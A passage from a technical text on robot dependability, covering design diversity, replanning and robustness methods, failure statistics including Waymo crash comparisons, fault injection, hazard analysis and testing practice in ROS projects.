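Supporters of design diversity can accept all this and still defend it, because a diverse system can be better than a single program even if its versions don't fail independently. Powell and colleagues point to a later study that analysed Knight and Leveson's results differently and found a substantial improvement in reliability over a single version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini are more guarded in *Modelling software design diversity*. They consider it clear that diversity brings some improvement, but find no agreement about how much, and they stress the difficulty of establishing the reliability of any particular system.

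Versions of a program that fail together don't always produce the same wrong answer. If two versions disagree, a self-checking computer like those in the Airbus disconnects itself, even when both are wrong.

Developers can make versions less likely to fail together by deliberately making them different. *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, by Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, describes how Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In the extreme case, the demands that are hard for one method are all easy for the other, and the versions never fail together. The coordinates and named places in the LAAS models were an attempt at deliberate diversity, but the experiment didn't measure how far it succeeded.

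The main objection to writing N versions of a program used to be that they cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If the same language model writes them all, however, it may be prone to errors on the same cases every time, and the variance term would then be large regardless of the number of versions. All of them would also inherit any fault in the specification.

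The formula also applies to neural networks, because it doesn't depend on how the versions were made. Two networks should share fewer hard cases if developers train them on different images, or give one laser measurements instead of camera images.

A practical advantage of networks is that they fail often enough for developers to count their shared errors. If two networks each misread 1 percent of 10,000 labelled pictures and their errors are independent, the expected number of pictures that both misread is one. With the difficulty function in the worked example, it is ten. Developers can make this count in one test run, whereas good flight software fails so rarely that nobody could observe enough shared failures to make the same comparison.

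## Coping with an uncertain environment

Even a fault-free robot would encounter roadworks, fog and badly parked vans. The 2005 survey by Lussier and colleagues describes two ways to make a robot robust to such conditions. The robot can choose each action afresh based on its current situation, so a barrier needs no special handling. Or it can follow a plan until it detects an adverse situation, then run a contingency procedure prepared for that case.

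### Deciding again at every corner

Developers can use a Markov decision process to build a robot that makes a new decision at each step. The model lists the states the robot can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each new state. Solving the model gives a policy, which assigns the best action to every state.

Suppose the parcel robot can reach the pharmacy in 10 minutes by a short street or in 15 by a long one. If the short street is blocked, the robot has to turn back and needs 25 minutes in all. With a 30 percent chance of a blockage, the short street takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 14.5 minutes on average, so under the policy the robot takes it. If the chance of a blockage is above one in three, the robot takes the long street. The policy also includes an action for the state "in front of the barrier", so the robot needs no separate procedure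 there.

A drawback of the method is the large number of states. With 300 street corners, 100 battery levels and 20 parcels that may or may not be on board, there are about 31 billion. The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly which state it is in, although Lussier and colleagues mention an extension for robots that don't.

Better sensing reduces a robot's uncertainty about its environment. The robot can look for obstacles with a camera, a laser scanner and a bumper at once, or combine several estimates of the same quantity. For example, it may estimate from its wheels that it is 10.0 metres along the street, with a typical error of 20 centimetres, and from its laser scanner that it is 10.3 metres along, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. A Kalman filter weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, so the laser estimate counts four times as much. The combined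 estimate is 10.24 metres, with an error of about 9 centimetres if the two errors are unrelated.

Contingency procedures avoid the huge table of states, but someone has to foresee each situation and prepare a response. Replanning combines the two approaches, since it is triggered by a detected failure but has the robot work out new actions for its current situation.

### A rover finds its way blocked

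A rover has to photograph sites A, B and C before an orbiter passes at minute 65. The drives to A, from A to B, and from B to C take 10 minutes each, and the drive from A to C takes 16. Each photograph takes 4 minutes. Visiting the sites in alphabetical order takes 42 minutes, which leaves 23 to spare.

A least-commitment planner fixes only what the mission requires. Here it would fix the order of the sites but not the departure times, so the rover could leave A at any moment from minute 14 to minute 37. A rigid timetable would fail if the rover reached B even a minute late. The flexible plan takes more computing because after every event the planner has to recalculate which times are still possible.

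At minute 19, halfway from A to B, rocks block the way. The rover tries the cheapest response first:

| Response | What it needs | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the drive | nothing new | 2 minutes | still blocked |
| Switch to rough-ground driving | a second way to drive | 3 minutes | rocks too high |
| Repair the plan | a planner that can change part of a plan | seconds | would finish at minute 73 |
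| Plan again from scratch | a planner and the current state | seconds | finishes at minute 63 |

A retry works if the cause of the failure was temporary, such as a cloud of dust that the laser scanner registered as a rock. Modality switching, or doing the same task another way, helps when the first method doesn't suit the terrain. Lussier and colleagues compare modality switching to a recovery block, since the executive tries one alternative after another and reports a failed plan only when none is left.

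Plan repair keeps as much of the old plan as possible. If it keeps the order of the sites, the rover must drive back to A, go round past C to reach B, and then return to C for the last photograph. Starting at minute 24, this takes 49 minutes, so the rover finishes too late for the orbiter. With a new plan, the rover can photograph C on the way to B and finish in only 39 minutes.

The new plan succeeds with two minutes to spare, so three more minutes of retries would have made the rover late. Developers therefore have to limit simple responses, such as retrying, by the time left in the plan as well as by the number of attempts. If even the new plan were too slow, the rover could give up B and finish at minute 49.

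### What plan repair cost on a simulated rover

In *Controlability and Makespan Issues with Robot Action Planning and Execution*, Gallien and Ingrand (2006) tested LAAS's IxTeT planner on a similar mission, with five photographs and two contacts with an orbiter. IxTeT found the first plan, which had 22 tasks, in 1.7 seconds. The researchers then added a sixth photograph to the mission while the rover was communicating.

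IxTeT had often repaired such plans by sending the rover to the new site and then back to the waypoint it had just left, even when the rover could have driven straight on. The repair removed links between tasks but kept constraints that the planner had added only to support those links. Once the researchers removed these constraints too, the repaired plan contained only necessary drives.

The search for the repaired plan took about 1.2 seconds, and loosening the constraints that tie driving time to distance took another 1.5 seconds. Planning from scratch would have been faster, but repair lets the rover continue with the parts of the plan that are still valid, whereas IxTeT interrupts every running task before it plans again. The improved repair still couldn't change the order of tasks, for example by moving a drive from before a contact to after it.

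When full replanning fails, IxTeT drops a goal with the lowest priority and tries again. It puts dropped goals back before the next full replanning if their deadlines still allow it, but retries each only once.

Least commitment often left the rover waiting needlessly. A search rule that favoured early starts helped, though Gallien and Ingrand report an improvement of only about 10 percent in one test. The same rule made most plans fail under IxTeT's older way of handling time, because it left too little room for tasks that ran long.

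### Plans that keep a way out

The rover could replan only because a second route to B existed. If the rocks had closed the only one, no planner could have saved that photograph. Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, therefore look for plans that avoid such dead ends from the start. They call a plan K-resilient if the robot can still reach its goal after up to K failed actions. The definition builds on states:

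- A state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal.
- A state is k-resilient if it already meets the goal, or if it offers an action that passes two tests. If the action succeeds, the next state must be k-resilient. If it fails, the present state must still be (k − 1)-resilient without that action.

In one example, a traveller wants to get from A to G on a map with seven places. The routes A–B–F–G and A–B–D–G both have three steps, so an ordinary planner might choose either. But the only connection from F to G is a train, so a traveller at F is stuck if it is cancelled. From D, the traveller can go by car, by train or through F, and so can cope with two failures. The RESPLAN algorithm gets a plan from an ordinary planner, then checks the states along it, both for when the next action succeeds and for when it fails.

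How large K should be depends on how often actions fail. If each of ten actions independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 percent. The chance of more than one failure is about 9 percent, and the chance of more than two is about 1 percent.

The guarantee has conditions that a real robot may not meet. Aineto and colleagues assume that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, which isn't true of a rover that gets stuck in sand halfway. Their plans also have no durations, so a resilient plan might bring the rover to B after the orbiter has gone. But they also rule out retrying a failed action, which is sensible for a rockfall but pessimistic for a dust cloud.

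### Training a network for changing conditions

A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. It selects an action again at every step, but it has no written list of states, and its robustness depends largely on the situations covered in its training.

The most direct method is to vary the simulation. Each training run uses a different friction, load, camera position or brightness, and the network learns actions that work across the whole range. In adversarial training, an algorithm instead searches for the conditions in which the network does worst and trains it on those. If J(π, ξ) is the success rate of policy π under conditions ξ, varied simulation aims to maximize the average of J over all conditions, while adversarial training aims to maximize the minimum.

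The two can favour different policies, as in this invented example, where 90 percent of the training runs take place on dry ground:

| Policy | Success on dry ground | Success on ice | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 40% |
| Careful | 90% | 80% | 89% | 80% |

Varied simulation would select the fast policy, while adversarial training would select the careful one. With the careful policy, a robot that rarely encounters ice would lose eight percentage points on ordinary days. The limits on the adversary also matter, because if it could remove all friction, the robot would learn to stay in the depot.

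Online adaptation avoids some of this compromise. A second network estimates current conditions from the last second or so of commands and movements, and the policy receives this estimate as an extra input. For example, if the wheels turn but the robot hardly accelerates, the ground is probably slippery. Developers can train the estimator in simulation, where they know the true friction. Both networks stay fixed after delivery. Other forms of adaptation change the weights during operation, which the 2005 survey advised against in critical systems.

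All these methods cover only the kinds of variation the simulator includes. For example, a network trained on a thousand brightness levels may still fail when a lamp flickers.

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. To measure their robustness, testers compare success rates before and after changing one thing, such as the lighting, an object or the wording of the instruction. Results from a small number of runs can easily mislead. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten runs before a change and six of ten after, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

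Rewording an instruction cannot by itself show that a model follows it. A model that always puts the cup in the drawer, whatever the instruction, will pass when "put the cup in the drawer" becomes "place the mug in the drawer". Testers also have to ask for a different object, such as the spoon, while the cup is still on the table.

### Replanning with a language model

Developers can also use a language model to replan. The robot's software describes the failed step, the remaining goals and the available skills in words, and the model writes a new sequence of steps. Developers don't have to foresee each situation, and the plan may include steps that no programmer wrote down, such as asking a passer-by to move a bicycle. But the plan isn't guaranteed to fit the battery's charge or the timetable, so a separate program should check it before the robot moves.

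If the failure report contains only "drive to B failed", the model has no information about the cause and may order the same drive again. A more detailed report, such as "drive to B failed: rocks 40 centimetres high across the whole path", gives it information it can use to choose another route. The software can also keep a list of failed actions and reject any plan that repeats one, much as RESPLAN rules out retries.

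Software tests with ROS by Zhao and colleagues give some idea of the possible gain. The best success rate rose more than fourfold once the models received error messages and could try again. But a robot's failed attempt, unlike a harmless failure to compile, may waste time or break a parcel.

A language model asked for a new plan can repeat its mistake if the wrong assumption is still in its input. Most of the failed agents that Wang and colleagues examined would likewise have repeated their mistakes after a rollback.

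### When replanning rescues a robot from a bug

The 2005 survey suggests that robustness techniques partly compensate for the lack of tolerance to development faults. A year earlier, Lussier and colleagues had distinguished the two more sharply. They used robustness for handling unexpected changes and knowledge that is wrong because the robot couldn't observe something, and fault tolerance for handling planner bugs and knowledge that is wrong because of the system's own deficiencies. When a plan fails, the robot can't tell which of these problems caused the failure, so replanning will sometimes deal with a bug by accident.

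When a bug in the update code leaves a closed street marked as open on the parcel robot's map, the robot can recover by planning a new route at the barrier, because its camera supplies information that didn't pass through the faulty code. If the planner only reloaded the stored map, it would choose the closed street again.

Replanning doesn't help when the sensor itself supplies the faulty information. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz describe a robot whose head camera is covered. The navigation software registers obstacles in every direction, so no planner can find a path, however often it replans.

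Their robot instead runs tests to find the cause. It first tries to see its own gripper. When that fails, either the camera or the arm could be at fault, so the robot moves its arm in front of its laser scanner. The scanner detects the arm, so the arm and scanner both work and the camera is the problem. The robot then sweeps its arm past the camera to clear the obstruction. The method needs a graph of which observations depend on which parts, and the robot can't consider a cause that is missing from it. Software can generate some of the graph from recordings of normal operation, but an expert may have to supply the rest.

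Faults in a planner's model of its own actions are harder to escape. Gallien and Ingrand found one in how IxTeT handled time. The model gave each task a range of possible durations, and the software narrowed that range whenever another constraint required it, as if the rover could choose how long a task took. For example, they modelled a transmission as taking 18 to 25 seconds, and it actually took about 21. The software often cut the permitted time to below 21 seconds, and the transmission then failed although nothing was wrong with the radio.

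In another example, a drive could take between 15 and 40 seconds. The motors that turn the cameras had to heat up for 10 to 12 seconds, and the rover had to be still when the heating ended. The software started the heating about three seconds into the drive, which left the drive only 15.01 seconds. A new plan that handled time the same way could have the same problem.

The remedy was to mark such durations as uncontrollable and use the 3DC+ algorithm, which adds waits, such as a later start to heating, so that the plan works whatever durations occur within their ranges. With this change, the simulated rover generally achieved all its goals, while the older version failed in some environments. The extra computation made each repair step take about three times as long. Starting or stopping a task took up to 0.01 seconds instead of 0.001, which hardly matters for a rover.

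A wrong model can also delay replanning until it is too late to help. Suppose the parcel robot has a 12-kilometre trip ahead and 30 percent of its charge left. Its model assumes that a kilometre uses 2 percent, but the true figure is 3 percent. The trip appears to need 24 percent, so the robot sets off. After five kilometres it has 15 percent left, just enough to return to the depot. According to the model, the remaining seven kilometres need only 14 percent, so the robot drives on. Just after the sixth kilometre, the model first predicts that the charge won't last. The robot now has about 12 percent left, enough for four kilometres, but it is six kilometres from both the depot and its destination.

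Replanning every minute wouldn't have helped, because each new plan would have used the same figure of 2 percent per kilometre. The robot could have corrected that figure by comparing the model with its own measurements. After two kilometres it had used 6 percent instead of 4, and with the corrected figure it would have turned back in time. A second planner with a differently written model, as in FTplan, might also have helped, unless its developers had copied the consumption figure.

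A successful detour can hide the bug, because developers who counted only missing parcels would never learn that the robot had changed its route. If the robot records each new plan along with the observation that triggered it, developers can trace the repeated closures to the map.

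## Measuring and forecasting failures

Developers can also use a log of detours, failures and repairs for fault forecasting, which helps them judge whether a robot is ready for the street.

### Hours between failures

A robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) is its total operating time divided by the number of failures. In *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots* (2003), Carlson and Murphy found an MTBF of about 8 hours for thirteen robots. RoboX, a museum guide robot, had an MTBF of 4.6 hours, and software caused 96 percent of its failures.

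If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot's chance of working for t hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF). The thirteen robots, with an MTBF of 8 hours, therefore have a 37 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure, and RoboX has an 18 percent chance. A 99 percent chance would require an MTBF of about 800 hours.

A constant failure rate means that a robot that has run for 100 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This is a fair approximation for a bug that depends on rare coincidences, but a poor one for a motor that wears out or software that developers repair every week.

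Crestani and Godary-Dejean summarise a later analysis by Carlson of 24 robots, used mainly in rescue work and by the military. The MTBF had hardly improved:

| Robots | MTBF | Chance of an eight-hour shift without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen robots, 2003 | 8 hours | 37% |
| RoboX | 4.6 hours | 18% |
| Later analysis, Inuktun rescue robots | 6.1 hours | 27% |
| Later analysis, upper end of the range | 20 hours | 67% |

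Mean time between failures (MTBF) does not include repair time. Rescue robots made by Inuktun and iRobot failed about equally often, but the Inuktun robots were available 90 percent of the time and the iRobot ones only 36 percent. If availability is MTBF / (MTBF + repair time), the average repair took about 40 minutes for the Inuktun robots and about 11 hours for the iRobot ones.

The result also depends on what observers count as a failure. Observers at the World Trade Center site recorded events in fine detail and counted 1.4 minor failures a minute. Military robots failed only 1.16 times a day, but 95 percent of those failures ended the mission.

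These robots communicated with a distant operator, and their most common failures were mechanical, such as dirt in the gears or a track coming off its wheels. RoboX drove itself around an exhibition, which strains the gears less but requires more software. The 96 percent figure therefore does not apply to robots in general, and data from the early 2000s are of little use for judging machines on sale today.

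### How far a car must drive without a death

Much newer field data come from driverless cars. Their serious failures are so rare that the main difficulty is collecting enough miles.

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause fewer than p deaths per mile. If the true rate were exactly p, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The company can claim its result with confidence C once this chance has fallen to 1 − C:

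e^(−pn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / p

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

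That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the cars need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 578 million. Estimating the fatality rate takes even more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate to within 20 percent would require 8.8 billion miles.

The formula works for any failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the parcel robot fails less often than once per 1,000 hours, its developers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, which twenty robots can collect in 19 eight-hour shifts.

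### What earlier evidence adds, and what an update takes away

The classical calculation leaves out everything the company knew before the first mile. It shows how unlikely the clean record would be if the car were no safer than a human driver, not the probability that the car is safer. Bayesian methods give that probability, but they need a prior, which specifies how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand.

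In a simple version, the prior counts as b extra miles without a death. After n real ones, the probability that the rate is below p is

1 − e^(−p(b + n))

Suppose a company judges that its simulations, track tests and experience with an earlier model of the car are together equivalent to 200 million miles of driving. It is then 89 percent confident of beating the human rate before it starts, and needs only 75 million real miles to reach 95 percent. But if the earlier evidence was worthless, those 75 million miles support the claim with only 56 percent confidence. The result therefore depends on how much the earlier evidence should count, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the car's safety.

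A software update raises the same problem, because the earlier miles were driven by the old version. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If a fleet of that size received new software every two months, each version would drive about 33 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would give only 30 percent confidence that the version's death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

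Most updates leave most of the software unchanged, so discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict, but counting them in full is too generous. Waymo uses separate methods to judge each release before it goes on the road, then uses its crash record to check those methods.

### What the robotaxi figures show

Two recent studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's own study covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five US metropolitan areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US car insurers, published it as a preprint.

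| Type of crash | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Nonfatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
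| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in the last three rows are rough estimates calculated from Waymo's crash counts. They are somewhat too narrow because they don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

The human crash rate is the hardest part of either comparison to estimate. Robotaxi companies have had to report even slight contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report crashes. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes on the same kinds of street, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82.

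Teoh and colleagues adjusted the driverless-car side of the comparison. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent and counted both, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars. These judgements are subjective, but the result agrees with Waymo's, which was reached by a different method. The two results are not fully independent, because both use mileage from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough of it.

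Some of the difference has little to do with driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty, so they had nobody inside to hurt. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. These objections matter when judging whether the software drives better than an alert person in a new car, but they matter less when estimating whether replacing today's traffic would reduce injuries.

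The counts of crashes with any injury or with an airbag deployment are large enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers on these streets. For serious injuries, Waymo's figures imply three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and when two are expected, there is about a 15 percent chance of seeing none.

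It is not yet clear whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable streets, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but this is very weak evidence because human drivers would also have none over that distance about one time in three. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. If Waymo had been involved in two, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately.

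Estimates for smaller categories are just as uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of crashes with cyclists 19 percent above the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 percent below to 269 percent above. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent above that of human drivers, based on two crashes. IIHS president David Harkey accordingly restricts the good result to "a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

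A crash rate also differs from the failure rate used for RoboX. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, and a car that another driver hits at a red light may have worked correctly. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for twenty minutes has failed without crashing. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, tells Infobae that aggregate safety figures can be used as publicity and to play down such traffic jams and other awkward cases. A complete forecast would also need an MTBF for failures that don't cause crashes.

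### Causing failures on purpose

Developers can't wait for rare faults to happen by themselves, so they use fault injection to put faults or errors into the system. A campaign has to settle four things, shown here for the parcel robot:

- What to inject: the speed sensor repeats its last reading.
- Where: in the message from the sensor to the navigation software.
- Under what workload: 50 simulated deliveries, some on hills and some in crowds.
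- What to measure: whether the robot detects the error, how long this takes, and whether the parcel arrives safely.

The workload matters because a frozen reading has no effect while the robot drives at a steady speed. Suppose 200 of 500 injected errors have no effect, and the robot copes with 270 of the other 300. Its coverage is 270/300, or 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 86 to 93 percent. Counting the 200 harmless errors as successes would raise the figure to 94 percent without any improvement in the robot.

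Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, injected noise into the depth camera of a simulated drone, which had to reach a goal without hitting anything:

| Typical error in the depth reading | Flight time | Energy | Successful flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 124 s | 67.5 kJ | 100% |
| 0.5 m | 130 s | 69.1 kJ | 99% |
| 1.0 m | 155 s | 86.9 kJ | 95% |
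| 1.5 m | 190 s | 108.2 kJ | 90% |
| 2.0 m | 262 s | 144.8 kJ | 82% |

The noise makes obstacles look larger, so the drone keeps planning detours. At the highest noise level, flight time and energy use more than double. A campaign that counted only crashes would miss this, even though a drone with a small battery might not get home. Wan and colleagues argue for such mission-level measures because the failure rate of a single processor doesn't show how an error spreads through the machine. For the same reason, AVFI, a fault-injection tool for driverless cars, measures completed trips, traffic violations and the time until the first violation.

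They also compared fault locations by flipping a single bit during the drone's calculations. A flip in the perception software usually did less harm than one in planning or control. A map of the surroundings contains many neighbouring points, so the correct ones can make up for a wrong one, but a steering command has no neighbouring values to compensate for an error. It therefore makes sense for developers with little spare computing power to protect planning and control first, at least against this kind of fault.

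### A car that sees things

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inject errors between perception and control. They change the list of vehicles that the control software receives and leave the sensors alone. The method can remove vehicles from the list or add ones that don't exist. A vehicle could be missing because of a dirty lens, a badly trained network or a bug, but the controller receives the same faulty list in each case, so the method can be used on cars with quite different sensors.

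In their simulation, a driverless car must cross a street on which five other vehicles have right of way. The controller predicts the gaps in traffic and adjusts the car's speed to pass through one of them. The researchers ran the scenario 8,695 times without injection and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of false perception injected. "Odds" here means the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without.

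| What the controller receives | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| One vehicle is missing | 5.20 times |
| Everything in one sector of the view is missing | 4.92 times |
| All vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 times |
| A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 times |
| The information is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| All vehicles appear too near or too far away | 1.46 times (could be chance) |

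Across all six kinds, the odds were 3.09 times as high, with a 95 percent interval of 2.51 to 3.85. The average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. Old information is dangerous because the other vehicles travel at up to 54 kilometres an hour and can cover almost nine metres in 0.58 seconds.

The threefold increase probably understates the harm a false perception does when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the software chose at random, once at the start of each run, whether the false perception would appear, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent. The average probability was 18 percent, so the controller received no false perception in about four out of five of these runs, yet they are counted as runs with injection.

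Other features of the set-up may exaggerate the danger. The controller was deliberately simple, and a commercial car might brake in an emergency where this one did not. The set-up also had only one junction, with traffic from one side.

Above all, the researchers chose how often each error appeared. The expected number of collisions from one kind of error is the number of times it occurs multiplied by the chance that it then causes a collision. Injection measures only that chance, so the number of occurrences has to come from field data. If missing-vehicle errors are a hundred times rarer than delays on real roads, delays may cause more collisions despite their smaller effect in the table. The mutations in the LAAS planner experiment have the same limitation, since nobody knows how often programmers make those particular mistakes.

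### One row of a hazard analysis

Before developers can count or inject a fault, someone has to think of it. Hazard analysis, the qualitative side of forecasting, is a systematic way to do this. The HAZOP method described earlier starts from the steps of a task, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. One row for the parcel robot might look like this, with scores from 1 to 10:

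| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | front camera |
| Failure mode | sends the same picture again and again |
| Possible cause | the camera's software hangs after a memory error |
| Effect | the robot doesn't see a person who steps in front of it |
| Severity | 9 |
| Likelihood | 3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 8, because the pictures still arrive on time and the watchdog stays silent |
| Priority | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
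| Remedy | reject a picture whose time stamp hasn't changed |
| Priority afterwards | 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 |

The row contains no measurements, but it shows a gap in the watchdog before anyone has been hurt. Testers can also inject the fault it describes and use the result to replace the guess in the detection column.

The priority is only a rough guide. A scratched bumper, with a severity of 2, a likelihood of 9 and a detection score of 3, also gets 54, but few people would consider it as serious as a blind robot. Many teams therefore address every hazard above a set severity, whatever its priority. The table also covers one component at a time, so it easily misses harm caused by mismatched assumptions between two working components.

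### Forecasting the failure of a single robot

All these estimates apply to a fleet or a design. For parts that wear out, developers can sometimes predict when a particular robot will fail and repair it before it does. *Anticipating Degradation* tests this on simulated swarms of 5, 10 or 20 small wheeled robots that collect items in an arena and bring them to a base.

The condition d of each motor and sensor starts at 1 and falls in small random steps. As a motor's d falls, it first draws more power to keep up its speed, then slows down. In the model, a robot keeps 88 percent of its top speed at d = 0.7, but only 50 percent at d = 0.5 and 12 percent at d = 0.3. A robot that heads for the base at 0.7 will probably arrive, while one that waits until 0.3 may get stuck on the way. Calling robots back too early also wastes time, and the best results came from a recall threshold between about 0.6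 and 0.8.

The simulated robots cannot measure d directly, so a detection program compares each robot's speed, turning and power use with those of the others, and similarly checks sensor range. It typically raised the alarm for motors at d = 0.63, which is within the good range, and for sensors at d = 0.52, which is rather late.

The study compares two responses to an alarm. Either the robot returns to base for maintenance, or it shuts down where it is and a new one starts from the base. With the same detection program, the swarms that sent robots back collected at least 64 percent more in every set-up but one. Robots that had shut down became obstacles and could completely block narrow corridors.

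Much of that advantage comes from the timing of the alarm, which suits a return to base but makes the shutdown method stop robots that could have worked for longer. When the shutdown method had perfect detection at its own best threshold, the return method performed between 16 percent worse and 50 percent better, and in most set-ups the two were within a few percent of each other. Sending robots back still lets people repair and reuse them.

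The exception was a swarm of five robots that had to stay within range of one another to know where they were. This swarm collected 60 percent less when robots returned for maintenance than when they shut down. Five robots were too few for this task in any case and tended to get stuck at the limit of their range. A replacement could use the network formed by the stuck robots and work for a while before it got stuck too.

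The simulation compresses wear into minutes and assumes that the base always has a repaired or new robot ready. The trip back to base is also short, because the arena is only ten metres wide. A parcel robot three kilometres from its depot would need a higher threshold, because its motor keeps wearing during the drive back.

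## How thoroughly fault avoidance is applied in practice

Lussier and colleagues claimed in 2005 that developers favour fault avoidance but seldom carry it far enough. Judging the second claim requires some idea of how much is enough, which depends on the consequences of failure. A drone that could fall on a street needs far more testing than a robot vacuum cleaner that could miss a corner.

### How much is enough?

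One standard is the failure rate the developers claim, which they can support with a long enough run without failures. This standard is fair, but a company can easily evade it by not claiming a rate.

A stricter standard requires developers to name a test, proof or design rule that deals with each serious hazard in the hazard analysis. For example, if the parcel robot's camera might repeat an old picture, at least one test should include that fault. Hazards missing from the analysis still go untested.

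Civil aviation has the most demanding standard. In a large airliner, any one kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation authorities therefore also examine how the developers worked. Under DO-178C, the software standard that US and European authorities accept, the required work grows with the harm a failure could do. For the most critical software, developers must link every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

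Suppose the parcel robot has to brake for a pedestrian or a red light. A test with both and a test with neither would pass even if the program ignored red lights. The aviation rule also requires a test with only a pedestrian and a test with only a red light, and the second of these exposes the fault. The rule is of little use for a neural network, because the network runs much the same steps for every picture and its behaviour depends on its weights.

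### What 141 robot projects contain

Open-source robot software falls far short of the aviation standard. Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Control Equations*, examined 141 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use ROS. The projects contained 184 controllers, the programs that turn a goal such as a speed into motor commands. The researchers searched each project for traces of testing, and some projects had more than one kind:

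| What the researchers found | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator set-up | 78 | 55% |
| Unit tests | 18 | 13% |
| Integration tests | 7 | 5% |
| Model checking or runtime monitoring | 0 | 0% |
| No trace of any testing | 51 | 36% |

The figure for simulation is generous because the researchers counted any simulator configuration as evidence of testing. Only one project supplied predefined runs (a circle, a figure of eight and a straight line), and no project had an explicit oracle. Most developers apparently judged the simulated robot's behaviour by eye. The unit tests mainly checked that settings had loaded or that the robot stopped when its commands were out of date. None tested how a controller behaves over time.

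This gap is serious because control theory often treats time as continuous, while a program acts in steps. Suppose the parcel robot is 10 centimetres to the right of its line, and its controller corrects the error at ten times its size per second. In continuous time, the error always shrinks. At 20 updates a second, each step removes half the error, so 5 centimetres remain, then 2.5. If an overloaded computer manages four updates a second, each step removes two and a half times the error. The robot ends up 15 centimetres to the left, then 22.5 to the right, and swings further out each time, but a test that checks only the settings passes at both update rates.

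GitHub is a poor guide to what companies do. It holds student exercises and research demonstrations as well as finished products, and a team that tests on a real robot may leave no trace of the testing in the code. Chur and colleagues therefore class the 51 projects without such traces as "unknown" rather than untested.

### What developers report

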